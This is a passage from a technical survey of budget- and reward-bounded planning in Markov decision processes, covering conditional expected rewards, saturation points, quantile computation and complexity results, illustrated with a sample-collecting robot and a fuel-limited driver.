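| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With 3 units of energy, the robot has to work quickly twice. With 4 units, it can collect one sample carefully, and with 5 it can collect two carefully. The best action depends on both the energy left and the number of samples collected. With 3 units left, the robot should work quickly if it has no samples, work carefully if it has one and leave if it has two.

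The planner can also swap the roles of energy and utility, storing the energy in the state and using the utility still required as the level. Baier and colleagues suggest this when the energy budget is fixed and the planner wants the largest attainable utility. The swap requires the lower-threshold program and its test for rewarding end components.

*Multi-Cost-Bounded Reachability Analysis of POMDPs*, by Bork, Katoen and colleagues, uses a more symmetrical construction that handles any number of budgets and minimums. Each threshold has a counter that counts down and switches to a special symbol when the run passes the threshold. The symbol means that the run has failed if the threshold is a budget, or has earned enough if it is a minimum. In the paper's example, a robot has 60 units of energy to clean six tiles of a hallway and reach the far end. The energy counter has 62 possible values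 and the tile counter has 7, so the unfolding has up to 434 copies of each state.

The robot cannot observe whether a cleaning attempt has worked, so it cannot track how many tiles remain. The unfolding is still correct, but a policy can no longer base its choices on the level. For models with such hidden information, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some policy reaches a given probability of success. If the controller can observe all costs and rewards, it can compute the levels even when other parts of the state are hidden.

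## Maximising the expected reward of the runs that reach the goal

A minimum reward divides runs into successes and failures, and a run gains nothing by exceeding it. If every extra unit of reward is worth having, the planner may prefer to maximise the average reward. But it is unclear how that average should treat runs that never reach the goal. Baier, Klein and colleagues (2017), in *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal*, leave those runs out. They look for the policy that maximises the conditional expected reward, which is the average reward of the runs that reach the goal:

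(sum of probability × reward over all runs that reach the goal) / (probability of reaching the goal).

A run's reward is the total it accumulates up to its first visit to the goal, and the maximum is over policies that reach the goal with positive probability. In verification, this maximum is a worst case, such as the longest expected running time of a program given that it terminates, or the highest expected cost of repairs given that a particular failure occurs.

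The reward level now means the reward already accumulated, so it starts at 0 and rises during the run.

### An example in which the best policy has to count

The main example of Baier and colleagues fits the robot that collects samples. A fair coin decides which of two sites the robot visits. At site A, it has no choices to make: it collects r samples (r is not a threshold here) and returns safely. At site B, it can leave with the samples it has (action α) or work (action β). Working collects one sample, but half the time the robot breaks down for good. Otherwise, it stays at site B and can choose again.

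Suppose the robot's policy at site B is to work n times and then leave. It survives with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the conditional expected reward is

(½ · r + ½ · n/2ⁿ) / (½ + ½ · 1/2ⁿ) = r + (n − r)/(2ⁿ + 1).

The following table shows the values for r = 2.

| Times the robot works at site B | Probability of reaching the base | Conditional expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.667 |
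| 2 | 0.625 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.563 | 2.111 |
| 4 | 0.531 | 2.118 |
| 5 | 0.516 | 2.091 |
| Always | 0.5 | 2 |

The fraction (n − r)/(2ⁿ + 1) is largest at n = r + 2 for every r. It is positive only if n exceeds r. Going from n = r + 1 to n = r + 2 doubles the numerator and slightly less than doubles the denominator, so the fraction grows slightly. After that, each step increases the denominator by a larger factor than the numerator, so the fraction falls.

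No memoryless policy is optimal. Always leaving gives r/2 and always working gives r. If r is at least 1, a memoryless policy that tosses a biased coin at each visit gives at most r, because its successful runs from site B bring back fewer than one sample on average.

The best choice at site B also depends on r, although a robot at site B can no longer collect anything at site A. Three samples raise the average if the runs from site A bring two, but lower it if they bring ten. With a budget or a minimum, the state and the level determine the best action, but here the planner also has to know what happens in the rest of the model.

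### Replacing the average by a sum

The algorithm avoids this difficulty by asking a simpler question first: can the conditional expected reward exceed a given number ϑ? For a policy that reaches the goal with positive probability, multiplying both sides by that probability gives an equivalent condition:

sum of probability × reward > ϑ × probability of reaching the goal.

The probability of reaching the goal is itself a sum over the successful runs, so both sides combine into

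sum of probability × (reward − ϑ) > 0, over all runs that reach the goal.

Runs that reach the goal with a reward below ϑ contribute a negative amount, those with a reward above ϑ contribute a positive amount, and failed runs contribute 0. These contributions are added together, so the planner can maximise each part of the sum separately. The robot's best choice at site B now depends on site A only through ϑ.

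### When the maximum is infinite

If the robot always starts at site B, working n times and then leaving has a conditional expected reward of n, because every successful run brings back n samples. The probability of success falls to 1/2ⁿ, but the average includes only successful runs, so it grows with n and has no maximum. With the coin toss, the runs from site A keep the average bounded.

Baier and colleagues test in polynomial time whether the maximum is finite:

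1. Look for an end component that contains a positive reward and from which the goal is reachable. If there is one, like the robot's sheltered bay, the maximum is infinite.
2. Merge each remaining end component into a single state.
3. Delete the goal. Then repeatedly delete every action that can lead to a deleted state, and every state that loses its last action.
4. If the start is still there and can reach a cycle with positive reward, the maximum is infinite. Otherwise it is finite.

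The last two steps find policies that can go round a rewarding cycle but never reach the goal. Following such a policy for many rounds before trying to reach the goal gives every successful run a large reward. In the example, the deletions remove the start if the coin decides the site, but not if the robot always starts at site B.

The algorithm also needs an upper bound on the maximum conditional expected reward. To get one, it sends failed runs back to the start until they succeed, and maximises the ordinary expected reward. This bound can exceed the true maximum because the total includes the rewards of failed attempts. For example, if every attempt earns 1 and succeeds half the time, the conditional expected reward is 1, but the expected total with restarts is 2.

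Restarts could also let a policy earn unlimited reward by failing repeatedly. To prevent this, the method withholds rewards until the run reaches the goal or their total exceeds R, the sum over all states of the largest reward available in each. A run that has earned more than R must have completed a cycle with positive reward, and once the model has passed the finiteness test, no policy that allows this is certain to miss the goal. Tracking totals up to R makes the computation pseudo-polynomial. If every policy has a positive chance of success from every state except the failure state, rewards need not be withheld and the bound can be computed in polynomial time. For the robot with r = 2, the bound is 2.625.

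### The saturation point

Consider a way of continuing from some state. Let y be its probability of reaching the goal, and let θ be the sum of probability × further reward over its successful runs. If the run is at level i, this continuation contributes

θ + (i − ϑ) · y

to the sum. The higher the level, the more the probability of success matters, because a failure loses everything collected so far. Compare it with a second continuation that has a lower success probability z and a corresponding sum ζ. The first is at least as good exactly when

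i ≥ ϑ + (ζ − θ)/(y − z).

At site B, leaving at once has y = 1 and θ = 0, while working once and then leaving has z = ½ and ζ = ½. Leaving at once is therefore at least as good as working once from level ϑ + 1 on. Only values of ϑ up to the upper bound of 2.625 matter, and for these ϑ + 1 is at most 3.625, so the robot should leave at every level from 4 on.

Level 4 is the saturation point in this example. From the saturation point on, an optimal policy can first maximise the probability of reaching the goal and then break ties by conditional expected reward. This part of the policy is memoryless, so the algorithm only has to compute a table for the levels below. The algorithm can find the saturation point by comparing this memoryless policy with each alternative action for one step, instead of with every other policy.

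### The linear program at each level

The algorithm fixes the choices at the saturation point L, then works down through levels L − 1, L − 2, …, 0. This is the same order as solving small remaining budgets first, because runs with less budget left have accumulated more reward.

For every state t and every finished level j, the algorithm stores the chosen action, the success probability y(t, j) and the sum θ(t, j). At level i, it solves a linear program with one variable for each state:

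minimise the sum of all x(s), subject to

- x(goal) = i − ϑ and x(fail) = 0;
- x(s) ≥ Σₜ P(s, a, t) · x(t) for every other state s and every action a in it with reward 0;
- x(s) ≥ Σₜ P(s, a, t) · (θ(t, j) + (i + rew(s, a) − ϑ) · y(t, j)) for every other state s and every action a in it with positive reward, where j is the smaller of L and i + rew(s, a).

In the third line, the right-hand side is a known number, as in back-propagation for budgets. The variables may be negative, because a run that reaches the goal with less than ϑ lowers the sum. The program still has a unique solution, since no end components remain after the preparation.

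In each state, the algorithm chooses only among the tight actions. If several combinations are possible, it takes the one with the highest probability of reaching the goal. This tie-break matters when the maximum is exactly ϑ, because the best possible sum is then 0, and a policy that never reaches the goal also scores 0.

For the robot with r = 2 and ϑ = 2, the computation at site B gives these values:

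| Level | Leaving | Working | Choice | y | θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | – | – | leave | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | leave | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | work | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | −1 | 1/4 | work | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 0 | −2 | 1/8 | work | 1/8 | 3/8 |

At level 3, the two actions tie, and the robot leaves because leaving is safe. At level 2, leaving contributes 0, while working succeeds half the time, in which case the robot brings back one sample more than ϑ.

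After processing level 0, the algorithm divides the start state's θ by its y to get the policy's conditional expected reward. If y is 0 or the quotient is below ϑ, no policy reaches ϑ and the answer is "no". If the quotient equals ϑ, the policy is optimal. In the example, the start state has y = ½ + ½ · 1/8 = 9/16 and θ = ½ · 2 + ½ · 3/8 = 19/16. The quotient is 19/9 ≈ 2.111, so the policy of working three times exceeds the threshold of 2.

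### Finding the maximum

The simplest way to find the maximum is to use each result as the next threshold. The first threshold comes from the policy that puts the probability of success first. Under this policy, the robot leaves site B at once, and the conditional expected reward is 1. With ϑ = 1, the algorithm returns the policy of working twice, which achieves 2. With ϑ = 2, it returns working three times, which achieves 2.111. With ϑ = 2.111, it returns working four times, which achieves 2.118. The next call returns the same value, so this policy is optimal.

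The loop always ends because the value rises each time and there are finitely many tables of choices. But there are so many tables that Baier and colleagues can only bound the running time by a double exponential in the size of the model.

Their refined version takes at most single-exponential time. For each choice at the current level, it computes the thresholds at which another action would become better, and tests them from the largest down. Each test narrows an interval that contains the maximum. Once no such threshold lies below the interval's upper end, the choices at that level are final and the algorithm moves to the next level. Later calls can reuse all the levels above.

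### How hard the problem is

Baier and colleagues give a pseudo-polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether the maximum exceeds ϑ. They also prove that this problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with memory polynomial in the input size. Their proof encodes the question of whether some policy can, with probability at least ½, reach a given state with a reward of at least R.

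The example shows why the tables can be large. Writing r = 2ᵏ takes only about k binary digits, but the best policy has to count up to 2ᵏ + 2.

For models without cycles, the question is PSPACE-complete. Polynomial memory is enough because a recursive procedure can explore one branch at a time and store only that branch. The procedure needs no saturation point. It also handles negative rewards by padding all runs to the same length and adding a constant to every reward, which raises every total by the same amount. The same method can therefore compute the minimum conditional expected reward if the signs of all rewards are reversed. For models with cycles, the exact complexity was still open in 2017.

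Baier and colleagues implemented a prototype in the model checker PRISM and ran it on a computer with two 4-core 2.13 GHz processors and 192 GB of memory. In the consensus protocol, the reward was the number of steps, and the condition was that the protocol finished with every coin showing 1. In the wireless network, the reward was the time until a given number of collisions had occurred.

| Model | States | Saturation point | Probability first | Maximum | Upper bound | Total time | Improvement loop |
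|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus, N = 2, K = 2 | 272 | 272 | 56.00 | 75.10 | 87.97 | 1.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Consensus, N = 2, K = 8 | 1,040 | 3,763 | 799.57 | 867.30 | 1,491.18 | 61 s | 6.5 s |
| Consensus, N = 3, K = 3 | 3,968 | 1,279 | 278.95 | 363.46 | 364.18 | 308 s | 3.7 s |
| Consensus, N = 3, K = 4 | 5,216 | 2,097 | 479.84 | 588.56 | 594.97 | 711 s | 8.4 s |
| Wireless network, 2 collisions | 28,598 | 68 | 32.00 | 40.00 | 40.00 | 91 s | 0.2 s |
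| Wireless network, 3 collisions | 35,197 | 152 | 67.34 | 92.00 | 92.00 | 96 s | 0.8 s |

N is the number of processes, and K affects how long the protocol's random walk can take. The "Probability first" column gives the conditional expected reward of the policy used above the saturation point.

The improvement loop was fast and called the threshold algorithm only three to eight times. On the consensus models, the finiteness test and the bounds, especially the upper bound, took most of the time. On the wireless models, an inefficient conversion between two ways of storing the model increased the total time. The upper bound for these models was already the maximum, so one call to the threshold algorithm with that bound as the threshold would have been enough.

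These results show that the method is feasible on small models, but they do not test all of it. The prototype could not handle zero-reward cycles, so it never had to solve the linear program at each level. It also used floating-point arithmetic, so its values are not exact.

### Negative rewards and conditional probabilities

The saturation point exists because the accumulated reward never falls. *Partial and Conditional Expectations in Markov Decision Processes with Integer Weights* (Piribauer and Baier, 2019) also allows negative rewards. Suppose a gambler wins 1 or loses 2 with equal probability in each round and can stop after any round, which counts as reaching the goal. A gambler who stops only when k ahead reaches the goal with probability 1/Φᵏ, where Φ = (1 + √5)/2 is the golden ratio, and has a conditional expected reward of k. Since k can be arbitrarily large, the conditional expected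 reward again has no maximum.

Now suppose that the gambler first tosses a fair coin, then plays if it lands heads and reaches the goal at once with zero reward if it lands tails. The conditional expected reward is then k/(Φᵏ + 1), which is greatest at k = 3, where it equals 3/(3 + √5) ≈ 0.573. This number is irrational, so no finite linear program with rational coefficients can have it as its optimal value.

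Piribauer and Baier prove that a polynomial-time test can decide whether the maximum is finite. If it is, some optimal policy is deterministic and depends only on the state and the accumulated reward, but it may need an unbounded counter. They can approximate the maximum to within any error ε in time exponential in the size of the model and polynomial in the number of digits of precision.

The problem becomes much easier if the planner wants to maximise a conditional probability instead of a conditional reward. An example is the highest probability of an accident, given what a monitor has observed so far. Češka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families*, use the same subtraction. The maximum probability of reaching G, given that the run reaches E, exceeds λ exactly when some policy makes

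(probability of reaching both G and E) − λ · (probability of reaching E)

positive. A run that reaches E first contributes the maximum probability of still reaching G, minus λ. With λ = ½, for instance, a state in E contributes 1/6 if that probability is 2/3, and −½ if it is 0. No reward accumulates before the run reaches G or E, so the algorithm needs no levels. On models without cycles it takes linear time, whereas the question about rewards is PSPACE-complete even there.

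To find the maximum, Češka and colleagues repeatedly narrow the range of possible values of λ. Restarting failed runs also gives correct probabilities, but it adds loops that slow value iteration. On some benchmarks, the new method was several orders of magnitude faster. According to *noDice* (2026), a paper on programs that combine random and unspecified choices, Storm now includes this method.

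### Raising the average by failing more often

Piribauer and Baier point out that a policy with the highest conditional expected reward may have only a tiny probability of reaching the goal. In the robot example, let r = 10. If the robot leaves site B at once, it always returns and brings back 5 samples on average. Under the optimal policy, it works 12 times at site B before leaving. This raises the conditional expected reward to about 10, but the robot breaks down in almost half of all missions. If failed missions count as 0, the average is about 5.001 samples per mission, barely more than before. The conditional average doubles almost entirely because missions that would have brought back nothing from site B now fail and are excluded from the average.

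This makes conditional expected reward a poor objective for a controller whose failures do serious harm. Piribauer and Baier consider the partial expectation instead, which counts failed runs as 0 rather than leaving them out. For r = 2, it is 1 if the robot leaves site B at once, 1.25 if it works once or twice, and 1.125 if it works four times. The planner can also add a fixed bonus for every run that reaches the goal. With a bonus above 1, the best policy in this example is to leave at once. The threshold test maximises a partial expectation with a bonus of −ϑ, so it subtracts ϑ from the reward of every run that reaches the goal.

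A planner can also use the policy from above the saturation point at every reward level. This policy prioritises the probability of reaching the goal, and a planner can compute it in polynomial time. In the experiments, its conditional expected reward was 8% to 27% below the maximum.

The objection is weaker in verification, where nobody has to follow the policy. If a rare failure can lead to very expensive repairs, an upper bound on their expected cost has to include that case. But the policy that attains the bound may make the failure extremely unlikely, so an engineer also needs to know the probability of failure under that policy.

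## Finding the smallest sufficient budget, and how hard the problem is

*Efficient Quantile Computation in Markov Chains via Counting Problems for Parikh Images* (Haase, Kiefer and Lohrey, 2016) describes an airport operator who wants to know whether 99.999% of passengers clear security within 30 minutes. Here the time budget is fixed and the probability is unknown. An operator who instead fixes the probability and has to choose the time limit needs a quantile, which is the shortest time within which 99.999% of passengers clear security.

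For a required probability p, the quantile is the smallest budget r with x(s₀, r) ≥ p. The level-by-level method finds it without extra computation by solving levels 0, 1, 2 and so on until the start state's value is at least p. Every larger budget is also sufficient. In the example with random costs, x(q₀, i) first exceeds 0.7 at level 4, where it is 3/4, and first exceeds 0.9 at level 6, where it is 1, so the quantiles for 0.7 and 0.9 are 4 and 6. The driver needs 5 litres for a probability of 0.9 and 7 litres for 0.95.

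When the threshold is a minimum, the quantile is the largest reward that the planner can guarantee with probability at least p. For the robot working in the river, the quantile at p = 0.7 is three samples, because 0.9³ = 0.729 and 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656.

A budget of 4 is enough for a probability of 0.7 only if the planner picks the best policy. If an environment makes the choices, the planner needs a budget that is enough under every policy, and so compares p with the minimum probabilities instead. Ummels and Baier call the first question existential and the second universal. For the example with random costs, the answers are:

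| Required probability of success | Budget, some policy | Budget, every policy |
|---|---|---|
| more than 0 | 2 | 4 |
| at least 0.7 | 4 | 7 |
| at least 0.9 | 6 | 9 |
| 1 | 6 | 9 |

The column for "some policy" is also useful when the goal is a set of bad states. With a budget below 4, no policy reaches the bad states with probability 0.7 or more. In general, the risk stays under p for any budget below the existential quantile, whatever the environment does.

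### When the search can stop

If no budget is large enough, a search through the levels never ends. The planner therefore first computes q, the maximum probability of reaching the goal with no budget at all, which takes polynomial time. If p is greater than q, there is no answer. If p is less than q, there is one, and Ummels and Baier prove that it is at most

k · n · c · mⁿ, where

- n is the number of states outside the goal from which a run can reach the goal;
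- c is the largest reward of any action in these states;
- m is the largest denominator of any transition probability;
- k is −ln(q − p), rounded up to an integer, and at least 1.

The proof takes a memoryless policy that attains q without a budget. From any state where this policy can still succeed, it has a path to the goal that visits no state twice. The path has at most n steps, so it collects a reward of at most n · c. Each step has probability at least 1/m, because its probability is a positive fraction with denominator at most m. So from every such state, the policy reaches the goal within a further reward of n · c with probability at least m⁻ⁿ.

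Now divide the budget into k · mⁿ portions of n · c each. Some runs reach the goal early, some reach a state from which they cannot succeed, and some stay in a zero-reward cycle forever. More budget would not help any of these. Every other run has a chance of at least m⁻ⁿ of reaching the goal during each portion, so the probability that a run is still undecided at the end is at most

(1 − m⁻ⁿ)^(k · mⁿ) < e⁻ᵏ.

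Only these undecided runs could still succeed with more budget. The probability of success within the budget is therefore greater than q − e⁻ᵏ, which is at least p by the choice of k.

For the driver with p = 0.9, only the village counts towards n, the largest reward is 3, and the largest denominator is 5, because 0.8 = 4/5. Since q = 1, k is −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.3 rounded up to 3. The bound is 3 · 1 · 3 · 5 = 45 litres, although 5 litres are enough.

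The bound can be far too high, but the quantile itself can also grow exponentially in n. Suppose the goal is to toss a fair coin until it lands heads 20 times in a row, and each toss has reward 1. The model needs 20 states besides the goal, one for each current number of consecutive heads. For p = 0.5, the bound is 20 · 2²⁰, or about 21 million tosses, while the true quantile is about 1.45 million. A small model can therefore require more than a million levels even when every reward is 1.

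The same formula bounds the universal quantile if q is the minimum probability without a budget. Haase and Kiefer derive a similar bound for models with random costs, under the assumption that every policy reaches the goal with probability 1. With Q as the set of states including the goal, C as the largest cost and w as the smallest positive probability, a sufficient budget under every policy is

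C · ⌈|Q| · (−ln(1 − p) / w^|Q| + 1)⌉.

For the example with random costs and p = 0.9, this gives 354, while the true answer is 9.

With an upper bound, the planner can also use binary search, testing the middle of the remaining range and discarding the half that cannot contain the answer. In the coin example, 25 tests are enough. Haase and Kiefer use binary search to show that finding a quantile is at most polynomially harder than deciding whether one given budget is enough. Binary search does not speed up the level-by-level method, however, because testing a budget of a million requires solving the million levels below it.

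Markov chains, which are MDPs with only one action in each state, allow a shortcut. If all rewards are 0 or 1, a run that collects exactly 2r must pass through some state t when its total reaches r. Ummels and Baier compute the probability of collecting 2r by multiplying the probabilities of the two halves and summing over all t. Each round doubles the reward, so about 20 rounds are enough to reach a million. Larger rewards can be split into chains of steps with reward 1. Together with binary search, this finds the quantile in time polynomial in the size of the chain, the largest reward and the number of digits in p. The shortcut does not work for MDPs with a real choice of actions, because the best actions in the first half depend on the values at its end.

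### When the required probability is exactly the best one

When p = q, no budget is enough if the probability must be strictly above p. If it must be at least p, a policy has to attain q, the maximum probability with an unlimited budget, within a finite budget. By the time the budget runs out, every run must either have reached the goal or be in a state from which the goal is unreachable. If a run could still reach the goal after that, the policy's probability of reaching it within the budget would be less than q.

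Ummels and Baier use this to simplify the problem. They remove every action that lowers the maximum probability and treat the hopeless states as goals. They then look for the smallest budget with which some policy reaches a goal with probability 1. If such a budget exists, the smallest one is at most n · c.

For the driver, q and p are both 1. Taking the pass would lower the maximum to 0.8, so the driver can only wait or take the ferry. The ferry can fail any number of times, so no amount of fuel makes arrival certain. If the ferry has closed, q is 0.8 and the outcome of every run over the pass is known after 3 litres, so a requirement of 0.8 needs exactly 3 litres.

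The universal question has no such bound. Suppose the environment chooses between two actions at the start. One leads to the goal or to permanent failure, each with probability 1/2, and adds no reward. The other starts a series of attempts that continues until one succeeds, where each attempt adds a reward of 1 and fails with probability 0.99. With no limit on the reward, the minimum probability of reaching the goal is 1/2, because the second action eventually succeeds with probability 1. With a budget of r, the second action succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99ʳ, which is at least 1/2 only when r ≥ 69, so the smallest sufficient budget is 69. If each attempt fails with probability 0.999, it is 693. Raising the failure probability further can make the smallest sufficient budget arbitrarily large, although the number of states and the rewards stay the same.

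Ummels and Baier give an example with the same effect but no bound for this case. A search through the levels still finds the answer if there is one, but without a bound there is no known level at which the search can stop and conclude that there is none. Requiring 0.499 instead of 0.5 avoids the problem, because p is then below q and the general bound applies.

### Possible and certain success

If the requirement is a positive probability or a probability of 1, it only matters which transitions are possible, and not how likely they are. The Dijkstra-like algorithm that Ummels and Baier use to find the pairs with minimum probability 0 covers all these cases in polynomial time. With rewards attached to states and counted when the run leaves them, it works as follows:

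1. Give every goal state the budget 0.
2. Take the smallest budget r that the algorithm has assigned but not yet processed.
3. Find every state s without a budget from which the run, after leaving s, reaches a state with a budget of at most r and passes only through zero-reward states on the way. Give s the budget r + rew(s).
4. Repeat the last two steps until no unprocessed budget is left. The remaining states have no sufficient budget.

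In the third step, "reaches" means with positive probability or with certainty, and under some policy or under every policy, depending on the question. A search of the transition graph decides each case. The number of rounds is at most the number of states, and no finite answer exceeds n · c. The case of certainty under some policy can take longer than the others, by up to a factor of the number of states.

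In the example with random costs, the algorithm only needs the lowest and highest cost of each action. To reach the goal with certainty under some policy, the planner picks the action in q₁ with the lowest worst-case cost. This is a₁, which always costs 3. The first step can also cost 3, so the required budget is 6. For a positive probability of reaching the goal under some policy, only the lowest costs matter. These are 1 for the first step and 1 for a₂, so a budget of 2 is enough.

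### Why a polynomial linear program does not make the problem easy

Solving the linear program for a budget of r takes pseudo-polynomial time, which means time polynomial in the value of r. The input contains r as a string of digits, and the running time is exponential in the number of digits, which is how complexity theory measures it. A budget with 20 digits leads to about 10²⁰ levels, and a faster solver would not help because the linear program would be too large to write down.

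Haase and Kiefer studied whether anything faster is possible. They ask whether some policy satisfies a condition on the total cost with probability at least τ. The condition can be a single budget or a combination of bounds, such as "at most 10, or between 20 and 30". Their answers use four classes of problems:

- PP contains the problems for which some polynomial-time randomised program answers "yes" with probability at least 1/2 exactly when "yes" is correct. The probability may be barely above or below 1/2, so running the program many times doesn't reliably reveal the answer.
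- The counting hierarchy extends PP by letting programs call on solutions to PP problems, then on solutions to the resulting problems, and so on.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.
- EXP contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time.

Each class contains the ones before it. A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as hard as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. EXP provably contains problems that no polynomial-time algorithm solves, so proving a problem EXP-complete proves that it has no polynomial-time algorithm. For the smaller classes, it is widely believed but unproven that complete problems have no such algorithm.

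| Model | Single budget | Combination of bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Markov chain without cycles | PP-complete | PP-complete |
| Markov chain | PP-hard, in the counting hierarchy | PP-hard and PosSLP-hard, in the counting hierarchy |
| MDP without cycles | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| MDP | PSPACE-hard, in EXP | EXP-complete |

For Markov chains without cycles, a randomised program can simulate the chain, add up the cost and output "yes" if the total meets the condition. The probability that it outputs "yes" equals the probability that the chain's total cost meets the condition. An extra random step at the start moves the threshold from τ to 1/2, so the problem is in PP.

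The problem is hard because solving it can require counting subsets. Given a list of numbers, a Markov chain can go through the list and add each number to the cost with probability 1/2. The probability of staying within the budget is then the share of subsets whose sum is within the budget. For the numbers 2, 3 and 4 and a budget of 5, five of the eight subsets qualify, so the probability is 5/8. Deciding whether at least K subsets qualify is PP-hard when the numbers have many digits.

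**General Markov chains.** If the chain has cycles, a run can take exponentially many steps, so a polynomial-time simulation may not finish. But the simulation only has to store the current state and the total cost, which takes little memory. Haase and Kiefer conclude that the problem is in PSPACE.

For the lower bound, Haase and Kiefer use PosSLP, the problem of deciding whether an arithmetic circuit outputs a positive number. The circuit starts from 0 and 1 and can add, subtract and multiply. The problem is difficult because repeated squaring doubles the number of digits at every step, so a few dozen operations can produce a number with billions of digits. Haase and Kiefer translate an addition into a branch between two parts of a chain, and a multiplication into two parts in sequence. The number of paths with a certain total cost then equals the output of the circuit. Comparing two outputs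 becomes a question about probabilities, but that question requires a combination of bounds, so the result does not cover a single budget.

Haase and colleagues later lowered the upper bound on the problem's complexity from PSPACE to the counting hierarchy. They put two runs in the same group if both use each transition the same number of times. Runs in a group have the same cost and probability, so it is enough to count them, and a theorem from graph theory gives a formula for their number. In *Computing Quantiles in Markov Chains with Multi-Dimensional Costs*, Haase, Kiefer and Lohrey turn this idea into an algorithm and report that a prototype can outperform the model checker PRISM.

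For MDPs without cycles, polynomial memory is enough to solve the problem, by the same kind of recursion as for conditional expected rewards. The problem is also PSPACE-hard, by reduction from a game in which two players take turns deciding whether to add the next number in a list to a running total. The first player wins if the final total is exactly T, and deciding whether this player can force a win is PSPACE-complete.

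Haase and Kiefer let the policy play the first player and replace the second with coin tosses. If the condition is "exactly T", the translation is immediate, because a policy can succeed with certainty if and only if the first player can force a win. With a single budget, however, the policy would gain nothing by adding numbers. Haase and Kiefer therefore give every cost of k a probability k/M of jumping straight to the goal, where M is a very large number, and a run that never jumps ends over budget. A run whose total cost C is within the budget B succeeds with probability about C/M, so the best policy aims for a total cost of exactly B.

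If the first player can force a win, the policy spends B whatever the coins show, and its success probability is about B/M. Otherwise, at least one sequence of tosses contributes at most (B − 1)/M. A list of n numbers has n/2 tosses, so the average falls by at least 1/(2^(n/2) · M). The threshold τ lies halfway between the two cases, and M is large enough that the approximation error does not matter.

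This result also shows that an optimal policy must sometimes depend on the reward level. If a policy that ignores the level were always optimal, an algorithm could guess such a policy and evaluate it as a Markov chain. Every problem in PSPACE would then belong to a class that researchers believe is smaller.

For general MDPs, the unfolding puts the problem in EXP. Haase and Kiefer show hardness using countdown games, in which one player names a number available in the current state, the other picks one of the moves with that number, and a counter increases by that number. The first player wins if the counter hits T exactly. Deciding who wins is EXP-complete. The first player can win if and only if, when chance replaces the second player, some policy achieves a total of T with probability 1. "Exactly T" combines two bounds, "at most T" and "not at most T − 1".

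The same proof applies to tasks with both a budget and a minimum reward. If each action's reward equals its cost, then a total cost of at most T and a total reward of at least T force both totals to equal T. Deciding whether a policy can meet both requirements with certainty is therefore EXP-complete, although deciding this for either requirement alone takes polynomial time.

All these classifications stay the same if the condition has to hold under every policy.

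### A single budget in a general MDP

Haase and Kiefer left open whether the problem with a single budget in a general MDP is also EXP-hard, and did not rule out that it is in PSPACE. Their trick with small chances of success does not extend to MDPs with cycles, because runs can then be exponentially long and have probabilities so small that the threshold τ would need exponentially many digits.

*On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018) studies the closely related problem of deciding whether an optimal policy for reaching the goal within H steps can begin with a given action. It proves that this problem is EXP-complete, which also resolves a question that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis left open in 1987. A limit of H steps is a single budget in a model where every step uses one unit of budget, so computing an optimal policy for a single budget takes exponential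 time in the worst case.

The proof treats the computation of the values as a program. If an action leads to two states with probability 1/2 each, its value is half the sum of their values. Apart from the factor of 1/2, each step only adds numbers and takes maxima. Balaji and colleagues show that repeating such a step H times can simulate any computation of exponential length. Since H has few digits, the model that encodes the computation stays small.

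This does not answer the threshold question. To choose between two actions, the planner may have to compare two probabilities that first differ after exponentially many digits, whereas answering the threshold question means comparing one probability with a given number τ, which has few digits. Balaji and colleagues leave open whether the corresponding question for expected rewards, which asks if some policy reaches a given expected reward within H steps, is equally hard. For a single budget, the threshold question is thus at least PSPACE-hard and at most EXP-complete, while finding the best policy is as hard as the unfolding suggests.

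Restricting the policies makes the problem easier. Ajdarów and colleagues show that, when the counter changes by at most 1 per step, polynomial memory is enough to decide whether one of their interval policies, with a given number and maximum length of intervals, achieves a required probability.

Negative rewards make the problem harder. *Computing Quantiles in Markov Chains with Multi-Dimensional Costs* leaves open whether any algorithm can decide the threshold question for Markov chains with negative costs, although it shows how to approximate the probabilities to any required precision. For MDPs, *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes* (2023) shows that computing quantiles is at least as hard as the Positivity problem, which is to decide whether a sequence in which each term is a fixed weighted sum of earlier terms ever becomes negative. Ajdarów and colleagues wrote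 in 2025 that an algorithm for the Positivity problem would be a major breakthrough in number theory.

### Coarser units

The hardness proofs for models without cycles depend on numbers with many digits. A planner who can accept a small error in the budget can avoid such numbers by measuring costs in coarser units. Suppose the new unit equals u old units, and consider a run with costs c₁, c₂, …, cₙ.

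Rounding each cost up and the budget down gives at most the true maximum probability, as noted earlier. If the run stays within the rounded budget, it also stays within the real one, because

c₁ + … + cₙ ≤ u · (⌈c₁/u⌉ + … + ⌈cₙ/u⌉) ≤ u · ⌊r/u⌋ ≤ r.

If the planner rounds the costs down instead, every run that stays within the real budget satisfies

⌊c₁/u⌋ + … + ⌊cₙ/u⌋ ≤ (c₁ + … + cₙ)/u ≤ r/u.

The left side is an integer, so it is at most ⌊r/u⌋, and the run also stays within the rounded budget. The computed probability is therefore at least the true one. The budget is rounded down in both cases, and only the rounding of costs differs. A planner who needs a lower bound on the probability of success should round costs up. If the goal is a set of bad states, the planner needs an upper bound on the risk and should round costs down.

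Solving both versions shows how much the rounding matters. Suppose each ferry attempt uses 2,130 millilitres, the pass uses 3,070, and the driver has 5,300. The true maximum is 0.9, because one ferry attempt and the pass together use 5,200.

| Unit | Levels | Probability, costs rounded up | Probability, costs rounded down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ml | 531 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 100 ml | 54 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
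| 1,000 ml | 6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 3,000 ml | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

With a unit of 100 millilitres, the two results agree, so 0.9 is exact. With a unit of 3,000 millilitres, the ferry's reward rounds down to 0, so trying the ferry becomes a zero-reward cycle, and the upper bound is 1, which is true of any probability.

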